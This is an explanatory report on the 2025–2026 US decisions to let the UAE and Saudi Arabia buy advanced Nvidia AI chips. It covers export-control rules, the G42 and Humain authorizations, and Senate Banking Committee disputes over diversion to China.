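# The Senate Banking Committee and the 2025 AI Chip Deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

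## Export controls, the committee and the Microsoft–G42 deal

In May 2025, as President Donald Trump toured the Gulf, his administration announced arrangements to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy very large numbers of advanced artificial intelligence chips from American companies, chiefly Nvidia. The Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs oversees the laws that govern such sales. Democrats on the committee objected that China could obtain the chips or use their computing power, and that the security conditions were unclear. They later objected to Emirati money in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The administration has answered that the United States can sell to friendly countries and still keep its best technology away from its adversaries.

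When the dispute over the 2025 deals began, chips bound for the Gulf had needed a US license since 2023, and Microsoft had already obtained some of those licenses. Its Emirati partner, the AI company G42, had a history of working with Chinese firms, and two senior House Republicans wrote to the White House about it in 2024.

### Licenses and country groups

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports of sensitive technology and tells him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how these controls work. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and can require a license before anyone exports one, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user within the same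 country, so the restrictions still apply after a chip has left the United States. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and grants or refuses the licenses.

An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item to a named recipient, often with conditions. According to a letter from House Oversight Democrats (2026), BIS normally consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy on each application, and career staff, not political appointees, make the final decision. The Democrats were criticizing the UAE approvals, and they wrote to ask Commerce's inspector general to investigate whether BIS had followed this procedure.

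Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, the buyer and the destination. BIS sorts destination countries into groups, and one country can be in several. Countries in Group B are eligible for certain license exceptions, which let exporters ship without applying for an individual license. Countries in the D groups lose some privileges. D:3 concerns chemical and biological weapons, D:4 concerns missile technology, and D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the UAE was in B, D:3 and D:4 until July 2026, when BIS moved it to a more favored group. Because the UAE was in D:4, a company could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a missile-related drone at an Emirati trade fair.

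BIS created country group D:4 for reasons unrelated to AI. The group became relevant to chips after BIS began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, because Chinese buyers could get around the restriction by buying the chips in other countries. In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed to investors that the U.S. government now required licenses for some sales to the Middle East. That October, BIS issued a general rule, effective November 17, 2023, that extended the license requirement to countries in groups D:1 (a national security list), D:4 and D:5. The rule covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia because both were in D:4.

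The 2023 controls also depended on who owned the buyer. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains, from the same date an exporter needed a license to sell to any company that was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was, even if the company itself was somewhere else. Sales to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai were therefore controlled because of both the subsidiary's location and its ownership. Renting a Chinese firm time on someone else's chips in Dubai was different, because the firm did not acquire the chips.

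### Why a banking committee

The Senate's standing rules give the Banking Committee jurisdiction over export controls, as well as banks, housing and monetary policy. In the House, export controls belong to the Foreign Affairs Committee. So when Elizabeth Warren and six other senators introduced a resolution in March 2026 to overturn a BIS rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, the Senate sent it to Banking, according to the U.S. Senate's *Providing for congressional disapproval under chapter 8 of title 5* (2026).

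Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, has chaired the committee since January 2025. Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, is its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. In February 2026, she pressed the Senate to condemn the chip sales to the UAE, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Andy Kim of New Jersey, both Democrats on the committee, joined her, as did Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a Democrat who does not sit on the committee.

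The minority cannot schedule hearings or issue subpoenas by itself. However, the 2018 act gives it an unusual power by requiring Commerce to hand over information obtained under the export regulations if either the chairman or the ranking member of the responsible committee asks for it. Warren could therefore act without Scott's agreement, and the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) reports that she relied on the clause in July 2026.

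### G42 and its Chinese partners

G42 is an Abu Dhabi holding company for AI businesses. It runs data centers and cloud services, has a health care arm, and helped develop Jais, an Arabic language model. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and one of the most powerful officials in the country.

The most detailed hostile account of G42 is the Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report that relies heavily on newspaper investigations. By that account, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, built close business relationships with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, and with the genetics company BGI (Beijing Genomics Institute). Huawei also helped build G42's infrastructure. The report adds that G42 was at one point under evaluation for the Entity List, the BIS blacklist of foreign companies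 that face special license requirements. In October 2025, the press reported worse allegations, about G42 technology and Chinese missiles.

G42 "allegedly committed" to sell its Chinese holdings in return for access to American technology, according to the Democrats' report. The Biden White House thought the bargain was working. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reported its view that the Microsoft deal had pushed Huawei out of G42. The Democrats are more doubtful. They cite Bloomberg's July 2024 reporting that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over G42's China fund, and they interpret this as an attempt to disguise G42's connection to China.

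G42 promised to divest its Chinese shares and to remove Huawei equipment, and the Lunate transfer bears only on the first promise. Moving the fund to another Abu Dhabi firm took the shares off G42's books but kept them under Emirati ownership, which is a weak form of divestment. Removing the Huawei equipment probably matters more for the security of American chips, because a shareholding gives nobody access to a data center. The fund transfer is not evidence that G42 failed to remove that equipment.

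### The Microsoft deal

In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The two companies would sell AI services across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, and would support a $1 billion fund to train developers.

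The deal stood out for its written security commitments. Microsoft (2024) described a "binding agreement" that gave assurances to the American and Emirati governments, both of which had been closely consulted on it. In a longer statement of November 2025, Microsoft wrote that this Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement covers the protection of buildings and networks, compliance with export controls, limits on transferring technology to others, the handling of data, responsible use of AI, and checks on customers' identities. It added that the two companies must meet or exceed US standards in each area. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between two private companies. Microsoft did not include the agreement's text in either statement, or explain who would find out about a breach or what would follow.

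On July 10, 2024, two Republican House chairmen, Michael McCaul of Texas, of the Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar of Michigan, of the select committee on China, raised concerns about the deal in a letter to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. They said they supported working with companies like Microsoft and did not ask him to stop the deal. But they feared that without robust protections American technology could end up with the Chinese Communist Party, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Moolenaar Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing* (2024). Bloomberg (2024) reported that they wanted the intelligence agencies to formally assess G42's ties to China. They also wanted a briefing before the partnership reached its second phase. According to The Japan Times (2024), that phase would involve restricted chips and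 model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained AI system.

In 2024, Republicans pressed a Democratic White House over G42 with much the same argument that Senate Democrats used against Trump a year later. The July letter came from two House chairmen, and it is not clear whether anyone on the Banking Committee objected at the time. Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties in both houses while drafting the agreement and changed the text in response, but it does not name them.

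The chips followed in two batches. Under Biden, Microsoft was by its own account one of the few companies to get licenses for the UAE, and it built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there, using a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s. The second batch consists of GB300s, which are far more powerful than the A100, a chip from 2020, so the number of physical chips is much smaller than 60,400. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) noted in its headline that Trump had said chips of this class would not leave the United States.

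Microsoft says that these processors go into its own data centers, where customers in the UAE use them to run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. G42 is a partner and a customer, but Microsoft keeps the hardware. This is the most cautious kind of Gulf chip deal, which makes it a useful baseline for judging later approvals that let G42 buy chips for itself.

In May 2025, Trump's officials outlined exports of hundreds of thousands of chips. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had still not issued the licenses, and that Microsoft had nearly run out of computing capacity in the UAE. "Thank goodness our license applications were approved when they were," Smith said.

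### The AI Diffusion Rule

Between Microsoft's two batches, BIS issued worldwide chip controls and then dropped them. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before leaving office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. The rule required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for favored destinations, and for the first time controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed AI models.

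It divided countries into three tiers. According to the Senate Banking Democrats' summary, the first could receive unlimited chips, the second faced a cap, and the third, the "countries of concern", could receive none. The UAE was in the second tier, as was Saudi Arabia, which was neither on the short list of close allies nor under an arms embargo. Both countries already needed licenses, so the main change for them was the cap. For many others, including Poland and Switzerland, the license requirement was also new.

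That helps explain why the rule met so much opposition. Nvidia and Microsoft fought it hard, arguing that it would stifle innovation and growth, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*. Microsoft already had experience holding UAE licenses, so it cannot have been objecting to licensing itself. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also mentions protests from American partners and allies.

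On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date and in the same week as the Gulf deals, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mainly cited the burden on American companies and the diplomatic damage from downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told his enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised a replacement.

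Commerce's press release had not repealed the Diffusion Rule, however, and in May 2026 GAO concluded, in a review Warren had requested, that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO also found that the order not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement while it prepared a formal repeal. The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed the rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

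For the eighteen months in between, exporters had to work out which parts of the regulations still applied. The January 2025 rule had folded older requirements into its new worldwide one, so a single paragraph held both the controls BIS had dropped and the controls it meant to keep. In practice BIS went back to the 2023 position, enforcing the license requirement for destinations in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from a few that also belonged to a favored group, and for companies with parents in China or another D:5 country, wherever the companies themselves were. A year later exporters were still unsure whether the requirement covered those companies, so BIS confirmed that it did in guidance issued on May 31, 2026.

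Warren found a more serious gap in the controls on sales by chip factories. A separate January 2025 rule required factories such as Taiwan's TSMC to presume that their advanced chips needed a license unless they had checked the customer. BIS wrote that rule after Huawei used a shell company to order what may have been millions of chips. In her July 2026 letter, Warren argued that this safeguard depended on the worldwide license requirement, and that because nobody was enforcing the requirement, factories could again supply unvetted middlemen in third countries.

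The end of the Diffusion Rule removed the cap on the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but they still needed licenses, unlike some other countries, because both remained in Country Group D:4. A Commerce official told Axios that week that the new deals would need the department's approval. The deals Trump had announced in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi could therefore go ahead only to the extent that BIS issued licenses.

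## What the UAE and Saudi Arabia were permitted to buy

### The May 2025 agreement with the UAE

The UAE had been asking for chips well before Trump's visit. In March 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon went to Washington, partly to seek easier access to Nvidia's products, and during the trip the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that the pledge helped the Emirati case and that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, spent several days in the UAE before the president arrived.

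On May 15, the US and the UAE signed an AI agreement in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion, the movement of exported chips to users or countries the US has not authorized. The White House did not say how many chips the UAE could buy.

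The figure usually cited for the agreement, 500,000 chips a year, comes from unnamed people who described a draft to reporters that week. Hawkins and colleagues' sources said the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027, with a fifth (100,000) for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centers in the country. Two people gave Reuters the same quantities and said the arrangement might last until 2030 (story carried by Malay Mail, 2025). At that rate, the UAE would receive 1.5 million chips from 2025 through 2027, or 3 million by the end of 2030.

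The draft apparently left open which chips counted as "advanced". One of Reuters' sources said a working group would define the term later, along with the security requirements. Hawkins and colleagues reported that G42 could end up with the computing power of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed it. If G42 received 300,000 chips over three years, each would have to match three to five H100s to reach that total, so the negotiators must have had Nvidia's newest models in mind.

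There is some reason to trust these leaks. Reuters' sources said that G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built at home, and the White House then announced much the same commitment. The quantities have not been confirmed in this way. One source told Reuters that opposition inside the government was growing, and a Reuters headline in June still described the campus deal as "far from finalised". Senate Banking Democrats cite both Reuters stories, but their report lists the 500,000 chips as a US announcement of May 14. The two governments' actual announcement, made the next day, was of a data center campus.

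### The Abu Dhabi campus

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build 5 gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi and run them with several American companies. The site would be the largest of its kind outside the United States. Commerce said the computing power was for American "hyperscalers" (companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run the largest clouds) and approved cloud providers.

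The first gigawatt is a project called Stargate UAE. G42 is to build it, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and Nvidia is to supply its GB300 systems, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The partners planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

Engineers measure data centers in watts because the power supply limits how many chips a data center can run. Gulf Today (2025) cited an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts would run about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips, and the full 5 gigawatts would run roughly 2.6 million. At 500,000 chips a year, the UAE would import about that many in five years, so the leaked quantity is consistent with the campus's official capacity. The total would be lower if part of the 5 gigawatts went to cooling, or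 if G42 installed later chips that draw more power.

G42's reported share is harder to reconcile with the plan. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and company disclosures, projects in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that the site will reach one gigawatt in early 2028, and thinks G42 probably owns the chips. A gigawatt would power about 500,000 GB300s, which G42 would need five years to acquire at 100,000 a year. Either an American partner such as Oracle will buy many of the chips, or G42 will get more than the draft gave it, or the site will fill up more slowly than Epoch AI expects.

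### Humain's announced purchases

Two days before the Abu Dhabi ceremony, Trump announced in Riyadh that Saudi Arabia had committed to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). The Saudi chip buyer was Humain, a new AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. In a joint announcement with Humain, Nvidia (2025) described planned data centers of up to 500 megawatts, with "several hundred thousand" advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models) over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s.

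Humain agreed to a $10 billion deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival, for another 500 megawatts within five years. It also signed a deal with Qualcomm for 200 megawatts starting in 2026 and formed a partnership with the chip startup Groq, according to Fortune (2025).

In November 2025, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington, and Humain raised its target to as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips in three years. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reports that the plan included sites in the United States, where Humain would not need an export license. The number therefore overstates what the kingdom itself would receive, although headlines tended to treat the plan as a Saudi purchase.

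Much of the capacity in Saudi Arabia was for American companies. In November, Humain announced that it would work with Elon Musk's company xAI on a data center of more than 500 megawatts (TechAfrica News, *Today's Bulletin*, 2025). xAI would be Humain's partner for the 18,000 GB300s promised in May. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, would install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh.

All of these were planned purchases, and the chips for Saudi Arabia still needed BIS licenses, even when American companies would use them.

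### The November 2025 authorization

On November 19, 2025, hours after Humain announced its new target, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized sales to Humain and G42. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved purchases of "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The wording leaves some doubt about whether the two companies had to share that amount, but Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that each could buy 35,000.

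Commerce attached security and reporting requirements to the approvals, which BIS was still discussing with the companies. Commerce said the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance" and tied them to the partnership agreements with both countries.

G42's limit of 35,000 chips is 35% of its reported yearly share of 100,000 and 7% of the 500,000 reported for the whole country. Humain's limit, also 35,000, is about 6% of the 600,000 it wanted, but nearly twice its first installment of 18,000. Because Commerce counted in equivalents, a company could perhaps use part of its allowance on another maker's chips.

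The 7% figure understates how much the administration permitted, because the draft reserved four-fifths of the UAE's chips for American companies, some of which already had licenses. Microsoft had received one in September. TechInformed, relaying a Reuters summary of a Bloomberg story, reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports to the UAE under the May agreement, after the Emiratis committed to a matching investment in the United States. Converting that sum into a share of the 500,000 would require knowing the models and prices.

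The November decision was a bigger step politically than Microsoft's licenses, since it let G42 and Humain own the chips.

Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that G42 now had the chips for the first phase of its campus. But TrendForce estimates that 35,000 GB300s draw only about 68 megawatts, a third of the 200 megawatts due in 2026. Semafor may have meant a smaller first phase, or American partners may be supplying the rest of the chips.

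### What has arrived

The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced a first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips in the spring of 2026, according to UAE Preferred's *UAE Advances AI Ambitions with First Nvidia Chip Shipment* (2026). UAE Preferred, a website that promotes Emirati business ties with the United States, linked the shipment to G42's projects and Stargate UAE, among others. Microsoft had been running Nvidia chips in the country long before that, so "first" presumably means the first under the new partnership. The announcement is evidence that deliveries had begun about six months after the authorization, but it is not reliable evidence of how many chips arrived.

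By then the campus faced the threat of Iranian attack. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces, and in March it damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

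In September, Reuters reported that Emirati officials were redrawing the plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four unnamed sources said the 5 gigawatts would probably be spread over a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defenses and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. Two of Reuters' sources expected the first phase to go ahead at the original site with extra protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish whether the changes would cause delays. In mid-November, Epoch AI still listed Stargate UAE as under construction.

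The clearest evidence of working hardware in Saudi Arabia is an announcement by AMD, Cisco and Humain at the end of August 2026. They said that systems using AMD's MI355X chips were running in the kingdom and serving Humain's customers there and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS largely ended case-by-case licensing for the UAE's most important buyers. It moved the country from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a group of favored destinations. BIS does not normally apply the chip license requirement to countries in A:5, so the move alone would have let nearly every buyer in the UAE get chips without a license. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved entities. Under the Federal Register text, an exporter can skip the license only if the final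 recipient and every end user are on the list. The rule sets no limit on quantity, so it does not cap G42 at either the 35,000 of November 2025 or the reported 100,000 a year.

A supplier needs no license to ship GB300 servers to a UAE ministry, because BIS approved all Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. These agencies can also receive other sensitive goods, such as military items and certain satellites, under a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. State-owned corporations do not count as agencies, so the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company would not qualify.

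**G42** and its cloud subsidiary, **Core42**, can also receive the servers without a license. Their approval covers only advanced computing items and expires on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS issues a further notice. BIS wrote that if the two firms "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply to keep their status, but it did not explain what becoming a US company would involve. The rule has no provision for taking back chips that arrive before the deadline, so G42 has a reason to import early.

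**Microsoft's UAE subsidiary** gets better terms than G42. It can buy chips without a license and has access to the wider range of sensitive goods, and its terms have no expiry date. The subsidiaries of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI get the same terms. BIS explained that companies building data centers also need some of the other controlled goods, such as thermal imaging cameras for security.

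**MGX**, an Abu Dhabi technology investment firm tied to Sheikh Tahnoon, is not on the list, and a supplier would have to apply for a license to ship to it. But BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. BIS did not say this about any other company and gave no reason for singling out MGX.

**An unlisted Emirati firm** needs a license, with no such assurance, or it can ask BIS to add it to the list. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS normally consults the Defense and Energy departments on license applications, but they have no stated role in this decision, although it could matter far more than a single license. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company that is not on the July list, was deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to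 CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). Its supplier would have needed a license for any of those chips that went to the UAE, unless BIS had since approved the company.

Even an approved buyer remains subject to part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts exports based on who the buyer is and what it will do with the item. For example, a supplier can still need a license to ship to G42 if it knows that the shipment will help someone develop nuclear weapons, or that a company on the Entity List is a party to the sale. BIS did loosen the controls on items and American support for missile and drone programs. Some of them no longer apply to the UAE, because they depended on its being in D:4.

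### BIS's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the change mainly as a reward for an ally. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, which the US had granted in September 2024, and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The accompanying Federal Register notice added that the UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and that the two countries have worked together for decades against Iran and its allies. BIS also said that it was carrying out the May 2025 framework and that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American data centers.

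In the economic part of this case, BIS valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, which is doubtful because the White House had put it at $35 billion for 2023. BIS seems to have counted the UAE's ten-year, $1.4 trillion pledge as money already invested.

Military cooperation is a good reason to sell the UAE weapons, but it doesn't guarantee that a data center will keep out Chinese users. The more relevant reasons were that the UAE has its own controls on sensitive trade and that BIS keeps an export control officer there who works with local authorities. BIS acknowledged that smuggling networks might try to exploit the UAE's new status and busy ports, and relied on cooperation with the UAE authorities to stop them.

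BIS expected the rule to reduce paperwork only slightly, eliminating about 50 license applications a year and saving $950. The number of applications is a poor measure of how much trade the rule affects, since a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### Saudi Arabia still needed licenses

The July rule made no exception for Saudi buyers. BIS said it was still enforcing the chip license requirement for country group D:4, which included Saudi Arabia when the deals began. A supplier could now send GB300s to Amazon's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi without a license, but would need one to send the same servers to Amazon in Riyadh. BIS would have to issue another rule to give Saudi Arabia the same terms as the UAE.

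This matters for Humain's latest plan, announced in October 2026, to install about 27,000 more Nvidia GPUs with 84 megawatts of capacity. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reported that the first were due before the end of the year, with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems following in 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that about 50 megawatts were for an American customer that Humain did not name.

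The new order and the 18,000 GB300s that Humain promised in 2025 total 45,000 chips, 10,000 more than Commerce authorized in November 2025. The excess is larger in GB300 equivalents because the Vera Rubin chips are more powerful. If both orders count against the same allowance, Humain will need further approval to complete them.

Nvidia has also become less predictable since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026. In *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, Hancock (2026) quoted Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who expected the company to honor its Gulf contracts but to focus more on compliance and on how customers use the chips. According to Hancock, Gulf governments were more worried that the upheaval would make the US government reluctant to approve further exports.

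## The dispute over diversion to China and security conditions

On May 16, 2025, the day after Trump attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus, five Democratic senators and two Democratic House members published a joint statement against the Gulf deals, *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI*. They wrote that the administration was offering very large numbers of chips "without credible security assurances". Two of the senators, Mark Warner of Virginia and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, sit on the Banking Committee.

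Three days later, eight Senate Democrats (2025) wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, urging them to reconsider the deals. Warren, Reed, Warner and Van Hollen sat on the Banking Committee. The other four were Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer, Slotkin, Chris Coons and Kirsten Gillibrand. They wrote mostly about China and American industry, but they also asked for human rights safeguards and suggested that the real beneficiary was Trump, because Gulf money had gone into his family's cryptocurrencies.

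Warren wrote to Lutnick and Rubio again on July 31, this time with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the committee. That letter was about keeping AI data centers in the United States.

It is unclear whether Commerce answered either letter in writing. The administration mostly made its case in press releases, speeches and posts on X. The Media Line's *Senate Democrats Warn Against AI Chip Deals With Gulf States* reported that Commerce and State defended the deals by saying there would be safeguards and foreign data centers would need US-approved operators.

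### Physical diversion

China would benefit most directly if someone shipped it the chips. The senators who signed the May 19 letter wanted guardrails against "downstream exportation" to Russia and China. They wrote that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had worked with Huawei, held joint exercises with the Chinese military and built relationships with Chinese military universities.

Sacks thought people were exaggerating the risk of diversion. At an investment forum in Riyadh he said it was not a risk "with a friend like Saudi Arabia at all", according to a Reuters story on radio station WBOW's website. The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025) reported that he wrote on X that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily deal with diversion. In June he said it was easy to check where the servers are because they come in racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, and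 "they don't walk out doors" (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*).

Others made the same argument. That August, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said chip smuggling "probably gets more airtime than it should", according to The National (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

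Later evidence contradicted Huang's claim. In December 2025, US authorities announced that they had broken up a network that had smuggled, or tried to smuggle, more than $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. A Houston company and its owner had already pleaded guilty, according to Newsio's *U.S. uncovers scheme to reroute Nvidia GPUs worth $160 million to China* (2025). A year later, Huang himself told the Banking Committee that "computers were smuggled" to China, according to Combs's *Jensen Huang tells US Senate 'computers were smuggled' to China* (2026).

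In March 2026, the Justice Department also brought a larger case, which it has yet to prove. It charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send China about $510 million worth of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Prosecutors say the group hid the real buyers behind shell companies. In another case that spring, one alleged conspirator told another, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA," according to court records found by Fortune (2026).

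The Super Micro charges prompted Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican on the committee, to write to Lutnick on March 23 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They asked him to pause and review all active licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China or to middlemen in Southeast Asia, naming Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. They wanted BIS to check end users in person before reauthorizing any license, and they wanted future buyers in the region to accept independent audits and automatically lose their licenses for a proven breach. They also asked Commerce to determine whether Nvidia's leaders had misled officials about diversion.

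Besides the charges, Banks and Warren cited a rise of more than 3,000% in Malaysia's GPU imports in a single year and a Financial Times estimate that at least $1 billion worth of advanced AI processors had reached China in three months of 2025. The shipments that researchers have traced individually add up to much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

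These cases weaken Sacks' argument about the weight of the racks. Weight makes it hard to steal a server from a working data center, but a front company can order a two-ton rack, take delivery and send it on as ordinary freight. The argument is still stronger for the Gulf than for Southeast Asia, because most of the Gulf chips are going to a few well-known buyers with large, conspicuous sites, where an inspector could compare the number of chips delivered with the number installed. Such a comparison helped draw attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company with Chinese roots. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed that it had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold. Singapore is investigating possible violations of export controls.

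No public smuggling case appears to involve chips sold to G42, Humain or the American companies in the Gulf, and Banks and Warren did not mention the Gulf in their letter. That is only mildly reassuring, because deliveries under the new UAE partnership seem not to have begun until spring 2026.

### Remote access

A Chinese company could also train a model on Gulf chips by renting time on them over a network. Warner and his colleagues wrote that they had fought to keep advanced chips away from China and from "those who would grant remote access to China". The signers of the May 19 letter feared that the Chinese military could use Gulf data centers to train models and then deploy them against American troops.

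As an example of diversion, Banks and Warren cited Wall Street Journal reporting about Chinese engineers who arrived in Malaysia carrying hard drives. The example shows that keeping chips in the location required by the export license is not enough to prevent diversion, because engineers can bring their data to the chips.

Sacks' remarks about heavy racks do not answer this objection. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, came closer when he promised "rigorous security guarantees to stop diversion or unauthorised access". The U.S. Department of Commerce said that the two governments would improve "Know-Your-Customer" checks, which establish who a cloud customer is, and that the campus's computing power was reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. Commerce did not say who could buy computing time from these companies, for example whether Microsoft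 could rent chips in Abu Dhabi to the Dubai office of a Chinese company.

In June 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which Moolenaar chairs, made a more definite request to Lutnick, asking that the government prohibit "physical or remote access by Chinese entities or nationals" at overseas data centers with American technology. Commerce's announcement of the campus had not included such a ban. In November 2026, BIS addressed remote access in the same interim rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule.

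### Chips for American buyers

The Democrats also argued that every chip sold to the Gulf meant one fewer for American companies. In the May 19 letter, they wrote that Nvidia's newest processors were sold out until the end of 2025, that even OpenAI was struggling to get enough, and that startups would have to wait behind Saudi and Emirati customers.

As evidence, they cited an October 2024 article and a February 2025 remark by OpenAI's chief executive. Both show that chips were scarce before the deals, but neither shows that Nvidia would put Gulf orders ahead of American ones. According to The Media Line, Nvidia replied that the deals would help the American economy, raise tax revenue and build AI infrastructure at home. The company did not say whether American customers would have to wait longer. In July 2026, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the UAE could have its chips "without compromising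 U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but it gave no figures on supply.

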